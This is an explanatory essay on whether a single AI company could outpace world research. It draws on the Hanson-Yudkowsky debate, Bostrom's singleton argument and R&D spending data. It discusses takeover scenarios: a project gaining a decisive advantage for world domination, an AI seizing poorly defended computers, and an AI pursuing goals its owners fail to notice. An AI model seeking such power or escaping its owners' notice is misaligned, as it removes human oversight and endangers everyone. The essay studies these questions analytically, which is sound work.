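# Can one firm out-research the world? Cumulative research, knowledge spillovers and the limits of a technological lead

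## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Companies, universities and governments all over the world carry out research, and each does only a small part of it. Some people conclude that a single artificial intelligence (AI) company is unlikely to pull decisively ahead of everyone else, because most of what it learns will reach others, and others will have found most of what it needs to know. The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has argued this since 2008. His best-known opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both think that an AI system able to improve itself might carry the project that built it past the rest of the world before anyone could catch up. If Hanson is right, very capable AI will probably arrive in many places at once and leave some balance of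 power among many firms and countries, rather than putting one project in charge, as could happen if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right.

### Four terms, and a bakery

The dispute uses four terms from the economics of innovation. *Research spending* is what a firm or country spends on research and development in a year. If a bakery pays two of its staff to spend January trying out new doughs, their wages and the flour they use are research spending. A new oven is capital spending and doesn't count. The *knowledge stock* is the accumulated useful results of past research. For the bakery, it is the binder of recipes that work, including some the founder wrote forty years ago, but not those for a kind of oven that nobody makes any more. Economists sometimes measure it by adding up past research spending and subtracting depreciation each year.

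A good is *nonrival* if one party can use it without leaving less for others. Any number of bakeries can use the same recipe at once, but they can't all fill the same oven. A *knowledge spillover* is a benefit that one party's research gives to others who did not pay for it. For example, when one bakery develops a new loaf, a competitor can buy it, work out that it contains rye and honey, and sell something similar within months.

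A nonrival recipe can still be kept secret. If the bakery locks its binder in a safe, the recipes remain nonrival, but they don't spill over to other bakeries. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how well a firm can keep its research secret.

### The argument in steps

Hanson has made the argument in essays and debates, in somewhat different words each time. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Research is cumulative. A new result builds on a large stock of earlier ones, and a technology that works well usually takes a great many results together.
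2. One firm does a small part of the world's research, so it supplies a small part of what the world adds to its knowledge stock each year.
3. Results spread. Firms sell what they find and competitors copy it, so rivals build on the firm's work and the firm builds on theirs.
4. A firm therefore cannot for long innovate faster than everyone else together, and unless it does, it cannot grow from a small part of the world into the larger part.

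The conclusion also depends on the assumption that whatever speeds up the firm's research speeds up other people's research by about as much. A firm with a thousandth of the world's researchers could still out-research the rest if each of its researchers became several thousand times as productive and nobody else's did. The phrase "everyone else together" also slightly overstates what outsiders can do. They repeat one another's experiments and miss one another's results, so their joint progress is less than the sum of their efforts.

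### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2008, in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. The more usual term is *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. Hanson allows that smarter machines may greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy, but he doubts there will be a local explosion. *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, one of his later essays, describes a local explosion as one initially small system quickly becoming vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

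Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has chosen a set of tools that help to improve one another: tool A helps people make a better B, B a better C, and so on back to A. UberTool may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements to itself and go on using its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering this business plan, and to say what it would take to convince them. Such loops exist, and Hanson counts them among the causes of growth. But favourable bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

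The nearest thing to a real UberTool that Hanson knew of was the team around Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, years before most people expected them. The team was skilled, had a long head start in computing, and explicitly planned to use its tools to make better tools. Yet it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and that these usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users, so he did not blame the team's limited progress on some missing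 insight.

Engelbart is a single case, and Yudkowsky had another explanation for it, which was that the loop of self-improvement had not closed. A better mouse helps an engineer to work but doesn't improve the engineer's mind. Yudkowsky called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. He thought that recursivity and the curve of self-improvement explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would have a great deal of recursivity. In a 2008 passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, Yudkowsky reasons that such a loop should either peter out rapidly, as improvements fail to yield further improvements, or run away. Moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. This argument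 is only about speed, so even if Yudkowsky is right, the explosion could still take place in fifty firms at once.

How many firms take part depends on what makes the best competitor much better than the second best, and Hanson listed several causes. The gap widens when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins help a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms need inputs from one another, when they work to shared standards, and when information leaks. The winners at the origin of life seem to have wiped out every trace of other forms. Farming and industry produced far less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily.

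Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on the list and added several, including a distinction between designs and machines. More than one party can use a good design, unless patents prevent it, but an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet may then be able to defend them against other AIs. Because ideas are nonrival and hardware is not, a lead in hardware could last where a lead in ideas would fade.

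Later in the debate, Hanson said he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue why, in a society like ours that also contained AIs, one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others. Yudkowsky addressed the spread of knowledge in a 2013 technical report, reprinted at the end of his and Hanson's book. If knowledge breeds knowledge, the country with the most should pull further and further ahead of the runner-up. This does not happen, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that knowledge soon crosses borders. At the time, China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out.

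Hanson could accept all of that. Yudkowsky replies that knowledge leaks between countries, but the improvements an AI makes to its own workings sit inside one system and need not leak in the same way. If they don't, the returns compound within that system. History gives Yudkowsky some support. Peoples who exchanged little information did drift far apart, and the Americas before Columbus were far behind Europe in technology. Both men think that leaks limit a leader's advantage. They disagree about whether an AI project would be more like a country that exchanges knowledge with others or more like an isolated continent.

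### Bostrom's single winner

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument for a single winner to a much wider public. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* to mean a technological or other advantage large enough to permit complete world domination. He pictures one project's system passing a series of thresholds. The first is the ability of a representative adult with access to the information and tools of a developed country. The next is what he calls the crossover, after which the system's own actions drive its improvement more than other people's work on it does. A later threshold is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.

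Bostrom's argument compares how long the climb takes with how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. He calls the climb fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries, and he judges a fast or moderate one more likely. Rival projects tend to be some way apart, as with nuclear weapons and rockets, which different countries built years or decades after one another. If the climb takes weeks and the runner-up is a year behind, the leader reaches the top before the runner-up has started. Bostrom concludes that without extensive collaboration beforehand, a "singleton" is likely to emerge, meaning one project with no remaining rival. The leader need not be large to begin with, and knowledge may spread at its usual pace but still reach rivals too late.

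### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in the same year that such a project cannot take over the world unless it can innovate, and therefore grow, faster than the world does. Suppose, for illustration, that a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's ability to innovate. To draw level with everyone else, it must double in size relative to them a little more than thirteen times. To do that in four weeks, it would have to double about every two days, whereas the world economy took about fifteen years to double when Hanson wrote.

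Feedback alone does not let one project out-research the rest of the world. Hanson grants that better software makes it easier to write more software. But if this effect is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, everybody speeds up and the project's share hardly changes. The project could keep its gains secret so nobody else could build on them, but it would then give up the revenue from selling them, which is how innovators usually pay for their next round of work.

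Hanson also found it odd that Bostrom's graph of the climb shows human ability and the ability of civilisation as a whole as flat lines, as though the project shared nothing and everyone else's tools had stopped improving. This seems a fair approximation for a climb of a few days, since the world does not improve much in a week, but it is a large assumption for one that lasts years. The objection is therefore strongest against the slower climbs that Bostrom also allows for. To argue against the fastest ones, Hanson needs a reason why no small project could move that fast.

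His reason is that intelligence has too many parts. Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean being good at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Both brains and computers do such tasks by combining modules, pieces that each do one job well. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that out-innovates the world across that range needs much better versions of all of them. Hanson did not believe that a project of the size that produced the first nuclear weapons or rockets could supply so much innovation. He compared superintelligence, which he thought no single project could invent, to industry, which took thousands of people and inventions and is spread across thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it would be powerful and involve iron and coal, might instead have pictured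 a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and making everyone in the city bow to him.

The blacksmith example illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because the two sides disagree about whether intelligence resembles industry in this respect. Hanson also allowed an exception for brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain. An emulation is of little use until it fully works, when it becomes enormously useful, so he could see how the technology might bring a sudden gain. It would move a lot of existing intelligence into machines rather than inventing more of it.

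Some of what Hanson wrote in 2014 is now out of date. He reported that people were bad at making software that makes software, and that programs might come to rival human abilities "in centuries". In his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended twenty years before, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. Programs now routinely write programs. His test still applies, because it concerns one project's speed relative to everyone else's, and a tool that anyone can buy speeds up everyone. The claim about thousands of modules looks weaker than it did.

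### Later versions

*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about a future full of brain emulations, contains a compressed version of the argument with fifteen numbered reasons. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In it, Hanson says that believers in a local explosion must suppose that a very powerful set of design innovations is waiting to be discovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough. Several of his reasons are about research in general. He says that research may be underfunded, but not vastly, that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Each reason gets a clause and at most a couple of references. A reader complained that the cited works make a much weaker case than Hanson's assertions do, and Muehlhauser,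 who counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the local explosion, agreed. The passage also mentions that an AI might grow by theft as well as by innovation, which the numbered steps above do not address.

*How Different AGI Software*, another of Hanson's essays, makes the case from statistics on how broad past innovations were, what they cost, how many people worked on them and how much those people shared. If the first human-level AI software comes from the same distribution, a great many teams and firms will build it, and none will be very far ahead. Anyone who expects otherwise has to think that AI is an exception, perhaps because it owes more to mathematics and basic theory, and that small teams which share little can therefore make unusually large and general advances.

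Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, thought AI looked much like other broad technologies, and described a future in which many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. He argued that progress often comes in jumps within a narrow field, but that the jumps average out over a field as wide as energy or transport, and "mental tasks" is wider still. He has since put the chance of a foom at much less than one percent. But the scenario he had in mind requires much more than a lead in research. The AI must also become an agent pursuing its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and its owners must fail to notice. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about how likely a company is to get far ahead with an AI that does as it is told.

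*Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (Liron Shapira, 2024) contains extracts from a debate with Hanson on Shapira's podcast, with second thoughts added afterwards. Hanson divides innovation into invention and diffusion, and says diffusion typically matters more. He adds that small parts of the world grow mainly by trading with everyone else, and that it is hard for them to grow much faster than the whole. Some have done so for a while and then declined.

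Shapira has three answers worth separating:

- **Diffusion inside one AI is trivial.** One part of a giant system can tell another part what it has found in under a millisecond. Shapira is imagining a system with more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity, which is to say a race that somebody has already won. The point has more force against a firm still on its way there, if thousands of AI researchers inside it share every result at once and outsiders see none of them.
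- **Accumulation may be the wrong picture.** In 1970 it would have sounded sensible to say that people play chess well because they collect openings and strategies in books and learn from one another's games. The program AlphaZero began with only the rules and a general-purpose learning method. This is a real difficulty for the claim about modules, at least in a game whose rules a machine can know perfectly. It is less of one for the claim that results spread, because a general method is also an idea, and rivals who learn of it can use it.
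- **"The world" can leave some of its members behind.** Its parts grow together as long as they are useful to one another or care about one another. The economy stopped needing horses for transport, and horses have had no share in its growth since. A leader that no longer needed anything from its rivals would have no commercial reason to keep trading with them. Hanson's picture of shared growth takes it for granted that the leader is still buying and selling.

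Hanson has not become sceptical of AI in general. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview that looks back on *The Age of Em* ten years later, he calls it a pretty robust prediction that AIs will eventually dominate the world, as farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers. But he expects trade, law, money and competition to last.

### Which premises are empirical

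Nearly all of the questions this argument raises are empirical. We can measure a firm's share of the world's research and, with more difficulty, how much of what it learns reaches other people and how soon. The history of technology can help us judge whether broad abilities come from a few large insights or thousands of small ones, though AI may not follow the pattern. Bostrom's two lengths of time, the duration of the takeoff and the gap between rival projects, are also quantities, but only the gap has a track record that anyone can inspect.

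The hardest premise to check is that feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the leader. It concerns firms whose own AI does most of their research, and evidence from firms staffed by people applies to them only indirectly. Logic alone establishes only that a project that starts smaller than the rest of the world and never grows faster cannot end up bigger. Even this does not quite rule out a decisive strategic advantage, because Bostrom uses the term to mean the power to dominate, and a project with a sufficiently superior weapon might have that power while producing a small part of the world's output.

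## How large is one firm's research beside the world's?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about $19 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2025, while the world spent close to $3 trillion. One of the leading AI companies therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of one percent of the world's R&D spending that year, which fits the second step of Hanson's argument. The share is smaller if one counts all past research, and much larger if one counts only research on AI.

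### What the world and its largest firms spend

The world spent $2.87 trillion on research in 2024, according to *End of Year Edition* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025), a set of estimates from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. That was almost 3 percent more than in 2023 and close to three times the total for 2000. China and the United States each spent a little over a quarter of it. Some of the total is a rough estimate, because where a country has no recent figures, WIPO assumes that its ratio of research spending to national income has stayed at the last known level.

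The European Commission publishes a yearly Scoreboard of the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research. They spent €1,446.2 billion in 2024. According to EFFRA's *The 2025 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2026), these companies account for more than 90 percent of the research that businesses fund worldwide. Amazon came first with €65.3 billion, according to İKV, a Turkish foundation that follows EU affairs. That figure needs some caution because Amazon does not report research the way other firms do. An earlier edition left Amazon out for this reason, although even conservative estimates put it at the top, as Science|Business noted in *EU private R&D spending ticks up, but still trails the US*. For 2023, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) ranked Alphabet, Google's parent company, first.

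The OpenAI figures come from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on its filing for a stock market listing give a range for research spending in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of computing went to training, research and internal use. This is the lower limit, because it leaves out salaries. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so total costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting about $5.5 billion for serving customers, paying partners and marketing leaves $11.4 billion, which is the upper limit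 because it also includes general overheads.

| Who | Year | Research spending | Currency basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2024 | $2,870 billion | 2015 dollars, adjusted for local prices |
| China | 2024 | $786 billion | 2015 dollars, adjusted for local prices |
| United States | 2024 | $782 billion | 2015 dollars, adjusted for local prices |
| European Union | 2024 | $424 billion | 2015 dollars, adjusted for local prices |
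| The 2,000 largest corporate spenders | 2024 | €1,446 billion | euros of the year |
| Amazon | 2024 | €65.3 billion | euros of the year |
| Alphabet | 2023 | €39.8 billion | euros of the year |
| Volkswagen | 2023 | €21.8 billion | euros of the year |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $7.81 billion | dollars of the year |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $19.18 billion | dollars of the year |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion to $11.4 billion | dollars of the year, estimated |

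The rows are not strictly comparable. WIPO uses 2015 prices, and American prices have risen by about 30 percent since then, so the world total would be about $3.7 trillion in 2024 dollars. WIPO also adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more research in some countries than in others, and the total would be lower without that adjustment. China's research, for example, is worth $786 billion in WIPO's dollars but only about $500 billion at the market exchange rate. Correcting for inflation raises the total and using market exchange rates lowers it by a similar amount, so $3 trillion is a fair round number to compare with a company's accounts.

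On that basis Amazon, the largest corporate spender on research, does a little over 2 percent of the world's research. Boast AI, a company that helps firms claim research tax credits, estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple now account for about 15 percent of what the Scoreboard's 2,000 firms spend, double their share a decade ago. That is 7 or 8 percent of the world total.

### From a year's spending to a knowledge stock

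Hanson's argument starts from the claim that research accumulates, and a single year's spending does not measure anything that accumulates. Economists estimate the knowledge stock with the *perpetual inventory method*, which they also use for machines and buildings:

stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year + spending this year

OpenAI's accounts show research spending of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. At a conventional depreciation rate of 15 percent, the 2024 spending is worth $6.64 billion a year later. Adding the 2025 spending gives a research stock of $25.8 billion, excluding anything the company spent before 2024.

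For a longer history, we can assume steady growth for simplicity. Suppose the world spends $3 trillion this year and has raised its spending by 4 percent every year. This is a reasonable middle value, since WIPO's figures imply average growth of about 4.5 percent since 2000, and the rate recently fell from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, according to Swisstech's *Switzerland once again crowned world champion of innovation*. Suppose also that one firm spends $20 billion this year and has doubled its spending every year. Research spending has grown faster than that at OpenAI, where it rose about two and a half times in 2025, and at Anthropic, where it rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

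With no depreciation, the firm's stock is 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which adds up to $40 billion. The world's is 3 + 2.88 + 2.77 and so on, which adds up to $78 trillion. With 15 percent depreciation the older terms shrink faster. The general formula, for spending that grows at a rate *g* and a stock that depreciates at a rate *d*, is:

stock = this year's spending × (1 + *g*) ÷ (*g* + *d*)

| Measure | Firm | World | Firm's share |
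|---|---|---|---|
| This year's spending | $20 billion | $3 trillion | 0.67% |
| Stock, no depreciation | $40 billion | $78 trillion | 0.05% |
| Stock, 15% depreciation | $34.8 billion | $16.4 trillion | 0.21% |
| Stock, 40% depreciation | $28.6 billion | $7.1 trillion | 0.40% |

The firm's share of the research stock is smaller than its share of this year's spending because the firm is new. It spent half of its all-time total this year, whereas the world has been spending on research for a long time. The difference between the two shares is smaller if old research loses its value faster.

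The firm's share therefore depends heavily on the depreciation rate, and 15 percent gives an odd result for the world as a whole. At that rate, everything researchers learned before 2000, including the transistor, antibiotics and the structure of DNA, makes up less than one percent of today's stock. The rate makes more sense for a single company. When competitors copy the bakery's rye loaf, the recipe depreciates for the bakery because it stops earning extra money, but the world still knows how to make the loaf. For humanity's knowledge, the rate should be well below 15 percent and the firm's share nearer 0.05 percent. For the latest methods of training AI models, which researchers replace quickly, a rate of 40 percent or more might be more accurate.

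The $78 trillion total assumes 4 percent growth stretching back indefinitely. WIPO's figures imply that the world has spent around $45 trillion on research since 2000, more than half of that total. Even if the estimate for earlier years were badly wrong, the firm's undepreciated share would still be below a tenth of one percent.

All these shares measure how much the firm has contributed, but a firm can use far more research than it contributes. OpenAI's engineers can read nearly all published research, and so can their competitors.

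### If both trends continued

The growth rates support Hanson's argument less than the shares do. The world spends 150 times as much as the firm, but the firm's spending doubles each year while the world's grows by 4%, so the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.92 a year. At that rate, the firm's yearly spending matches the world's in about 7.7 years. At Anthropic's recent pace of fivefold growth a year, it would take a little over three years.

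The firm's accumulated research would take longer to catch up than its annual spending. When its spending matched everyone else's, at about $4 trillion a year, its accumulated research would be about 8 percent as large as theirs without depreciation, or 32 percent at a depreciation rate of 15 percent. The two totals would be equal about four years later without depreciation, or two years later with it.

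Someone would have to pay the four trillion dollars, which is about a seventh of what the American economy produced in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI spent more on research than it took in from customers, $19.18 billion against $13.07 billion, and investors covered the difference. Investors can do this for a company that needs tens of billions, but not for one that needs trillions every year, so the firm's revenue eventually has to grow about as fast as its research. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and then rose by 47 percent in the third, to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is a sharp slowdown, but growth of 47 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, so revenue has not held Anthropic back so far.

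Chips and electricity may be the tighter limit. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it has. Its computing costs were about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. About half of that was for short-term computing, which costs more per unit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this spending to the company's return to an operating loss. The firm can therefore grow faster than its suppliers build, but only by paying extra, and doubling its spending then less than doubles its research.

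The contracts Anthropic has already signed give some idea of how far the growth can go. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports commitments of $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months. The $70 billion is not quite double the third quarter's computing costs, which come to about $39 billion at an annual rate. Tom's Hardware puts the five largest deals at an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which would be part of a second doubling. Growing from $20 billion to $4 trillion takes more than seven doublings, and only some of the computing would go to research.

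Other firms are also growing, which affects how large a share any one of them can reach. If one AI company doubles its research spending every year while everyone else's grows by 4 percent, it accounts for half the world's spending in less than eight years and nearly all of it some years later. If ten companies of that size do the same, each has about 9 percent after those eight years, and none can ever exceed 10 percent. That would be the rise of an industry, which Hanson readily accepts. A single firm's share can keep climbing towards the whole only if the firm also grows faster than its AI rivals.

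China is the nearest precedent for a shift this large. Its research spending rose almost twentyfold between 2000 and 2024, and its share of the world total rose by more than 23 percentage points, which Bonaglia and colleagues call unprecedented in recent innovation statistics. That rise took 24 years in a country of more than a billion people, with average growth of about 13 percent a year. AI companies are growing far faster, from a far smaller base. Their next few doublings would be very unusual by this standard, though that does not mean they must slow down soon.

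### What the spending figures leave out

Much of what people know did not come from funded research. The bakery depends on yeast, milling and ovens, which people developed long before anyone was paid to do research, and on tricks its staff learned while baking. Hanson doubted that a team like Engelbart's could supply enough such knowledge by itself. If this knowledge could be included in the world's total, the firm's share would be even smaller.

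Wider measures of spending capture a little of it. The Jordan Times' *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* reports a WIPO estimate that 29 economies, excluding China, invested a total of more than $10 trillion in research, software, data, brands, design and organisational know-how in 2025. A firm spending $20 billion would account for less than 0.2 percent of that. The total is too broad in some ways, since a brand is hardly knowledge in the sense that matters here, and still too narrow in others.

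What firms count as research also varies, and AI companies count a lot. Anthropic's research costs are mostly computing, and they include training new models as well as experiments. A long training run that produces a model for sale is more like production than research. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, more than half of its research spending, and Zitron takes this to be mainly the cost of training. A good part of that money covers Microsoft's chips and buildings. A company that buys its own chips records the purchase as capital spending, but one that rents them to train a model counts the rent as research. For both reasons, the figure of 0.67 percent probably overstates the firm's share of the world's research.

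The adjustment for local prices works better for wages than for chips. A Chinese company can hire an engineer for less than a Californian one pays, so its research budget buys more than the exchange rate suggests. It gets no such discount on advanced chips, which sell on a world market. As computing makes up more of AI research, the adjustment will overstate Chinese AI spending.

Spending also doesn't measure results. Jacobs mentions in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI shut down its video model Sora in 2026. Whatever it spent on developing Sora remains in its measured stock, though the engineers may have learned things they will use elsewhere. The world's $3 trillion also paid for many drugs that did not work, so failures distort the firm's share only if its failure rate differs from everyone else's.

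Work done by AI causes a more serious problem, because the accounts record it at the cost of running the model. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. If Claude uses $5 of computing to do a job that would have cost $100 in wages, research spending goes up by $5. A firm whose AI does most of its research could then produce a much larger share of the world's research results than of the world's research spending. If its rivals use equally good AI, their spending understates their research to the same degree, and the firm's standing among them does not change.

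### A share of what?

WIPO's total includes research on cancer drugs, jet engines and wheat. An AI company does not compete with most of this research, and its share is much larger when that research is left out. Twenty billion dollars is a little over 1 percent of what the Scoreboard's 2,000 firms spent on research in 2024. Software companies accounted for 24.9 percent of that spending, or about €360 billion, and $20 billion is about 5 percent of this amount.

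Any figure for AI research alone is a guess, because the Scoreboard sorts firms by industry and a firm like Amazon does many kinds of research. If the five largest spenders devote a third of their research spending to AI, they spend about $80 billion on it. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic brings the total to roughly $110 billion, of which a firm spending $20 billion would account for 18 percent. Including universities, Chinese companies and smaller firms would lower that share, and defining AI research more strictly would raise it, but either way it would be many times 0.67 percent.

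Computing power for AI experiments is concentrated in even fewer organisations, since few can afford much of it. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing for all purposes in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than that for research alone. If these two were the only companies running large experiments, OpenAI would have at least 59 percent of the total. Google, Meta and the Chinese companies run them too, so a share between a tenth and a third seems plausible for a leading firm. A more exact estimate is hard to make, partly because Anthropic runs all its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between research and serving customers.

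The right total to compare a firm's research with depends on the claim. In Hanson's fourth step, a firm out-innovates everyone else combined and so outgrows them. Such a firm would need to be good at most of what the economy does, so the comparison should use the full $3 trillion. One of the narrower totals is more suitable if the question is only which company will find the next large improvement in AI.

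Hanson's side can object that AI research depends on work outside the field. The computer hardware companies in the Scoreboard spent about €318 billion on research in 2024, and nobody could train a large model without their chips. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI company could get far by itself, but little reason to think it will stay level with its rivals, since they rent the same chips and benefit from the same hardware research. A company that does under one percent of the world's research could therefore still do a fifth of the research that determines whether it leads its competitors. It could turn a lead over them into a lead over the whole economy only if its AI could also do the work of the chemists and engineers it does not employ.

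## Does a small share of research mean a small lead?

A firm's share of all the research ever done is a poor guide to how far ahead of its rivals it can get. Its lead depends on how much it knows that they don't, which can be a good deal even if it has contributed very little to the world's total. The model of research that economists use helps distinguish the two quantities.

### How research effort turns into ideas

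The central equation, as Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets it out, is the *idea production function*:

new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (knowledge stock)^φ

The sign ^ means "to the power of". Research effort is the number of researchers, or the number that a research budget could pay for. The knowledge stock now consists of results rather than past spending, and economists usually measure it by how productive those results make people or machines.

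The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they find only 68 percent more, because some of them are working on the same thing.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how earlier ideas affect the search for new ones. Earlier ideas help, as when a chemist uses a computer to screen compounds, but they also use up the easy discoveries, which makes the next one harder to find. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is.

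Steady percentage growth can get harder even when φ is above zero. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock has grown fourfold. Each researcher now finds twice as many ideas a year, but each idea is a quarter as large relative to the stock, so each researcher produces half as much percentage growth as before. Jones writes β (beta) for 1 − φ, which measures how quickly each further percentage improvement gets harder. A fixed number of researchers can sustain steady percentage growth only if β is zero.

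### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt to measure β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a working paper that the American Economic Review published in 2020. It calculates research productivity for each field by dividing the yearly rate of improvement by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker.

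Their main example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35 percent a year. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the research of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. By the end of the period, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, though the factor ranged from 8 to 26 depending on which research they counted.

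| Field | Years | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 |
| Cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | not comparable |
| Listed US firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

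Chips have a lower β than the whole economy, even though their research productivity fell faster, because they improved so much more. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, and three million to the power of 0.2 is about 20, close to the measured 18-fold fall in research productivity. A β of 0.2 means a φ of 0.8, so earlier chip research greatly helped later chip research. For the whole economy φ is about −2, so the depletion of ideas outweighs the help from earlier research.

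There are exceptions, such as cotton by one of the two measures. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s. After that, the gain per trial fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as a change in regulation or market structure, looks like a shortage of ideas in their figures. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead counted patents and matched them to all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose, and so did measures that give more weight to important patents. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was about as strong as in earlier decades. The part of growth that patents don't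 explain declined. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, so their results leave the question open without refuting the earlier finding.

They also estimated that a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more by the mid-2010s. This is a correlation, and it may not hold for AI companies. If it does, a firm that doubles its research budget every year will produce far fewer than twice as many new ideas as the year before.

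*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) studies American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. The only explanation it finds large enough to account for the increase is that innovations now go out of date sooner, because rivals' research has also improved. AI might strengthen this effect. In a theoretical model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI speeds up everyone's innovation and so shortens how long each innovator stays ahead.

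The two accounts are about equally discouraging for a firm in the lead. If Bloom and colleagues are right, each further step takes the leader more researchers, while followers are still working on easier steps. Ando and colleagues argue instead that the steps are no harder but rivals make each one obsolete sooner. But they also found that research raised output more at firms that already led their industries.

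### A firm with one percent of the effort

Suppose the world has a public stock of one million ideas and adds 40,000 a year, all equally useful. A firm with 1 percent of the world's research effort finds about 400 of the new ones. If λ is 0.75, the world would have found only 300 fewer without the firm, because other people would have found the remaining 100.

The firm can also build on other people's ideas. If it has always done 1 percent of the research, it has found 10,000 of the million ideas, but its researchers can read about nearly all the rest. With the chip industry's φ of 0.8, having a hundred times as many ideas to build on makes them about 40 times as productive. Bazzichi and colleagues give the example of Edison's plan for lighting homes, which combined his own light bulb with the kind of network that gas companies already used to supply their customers.

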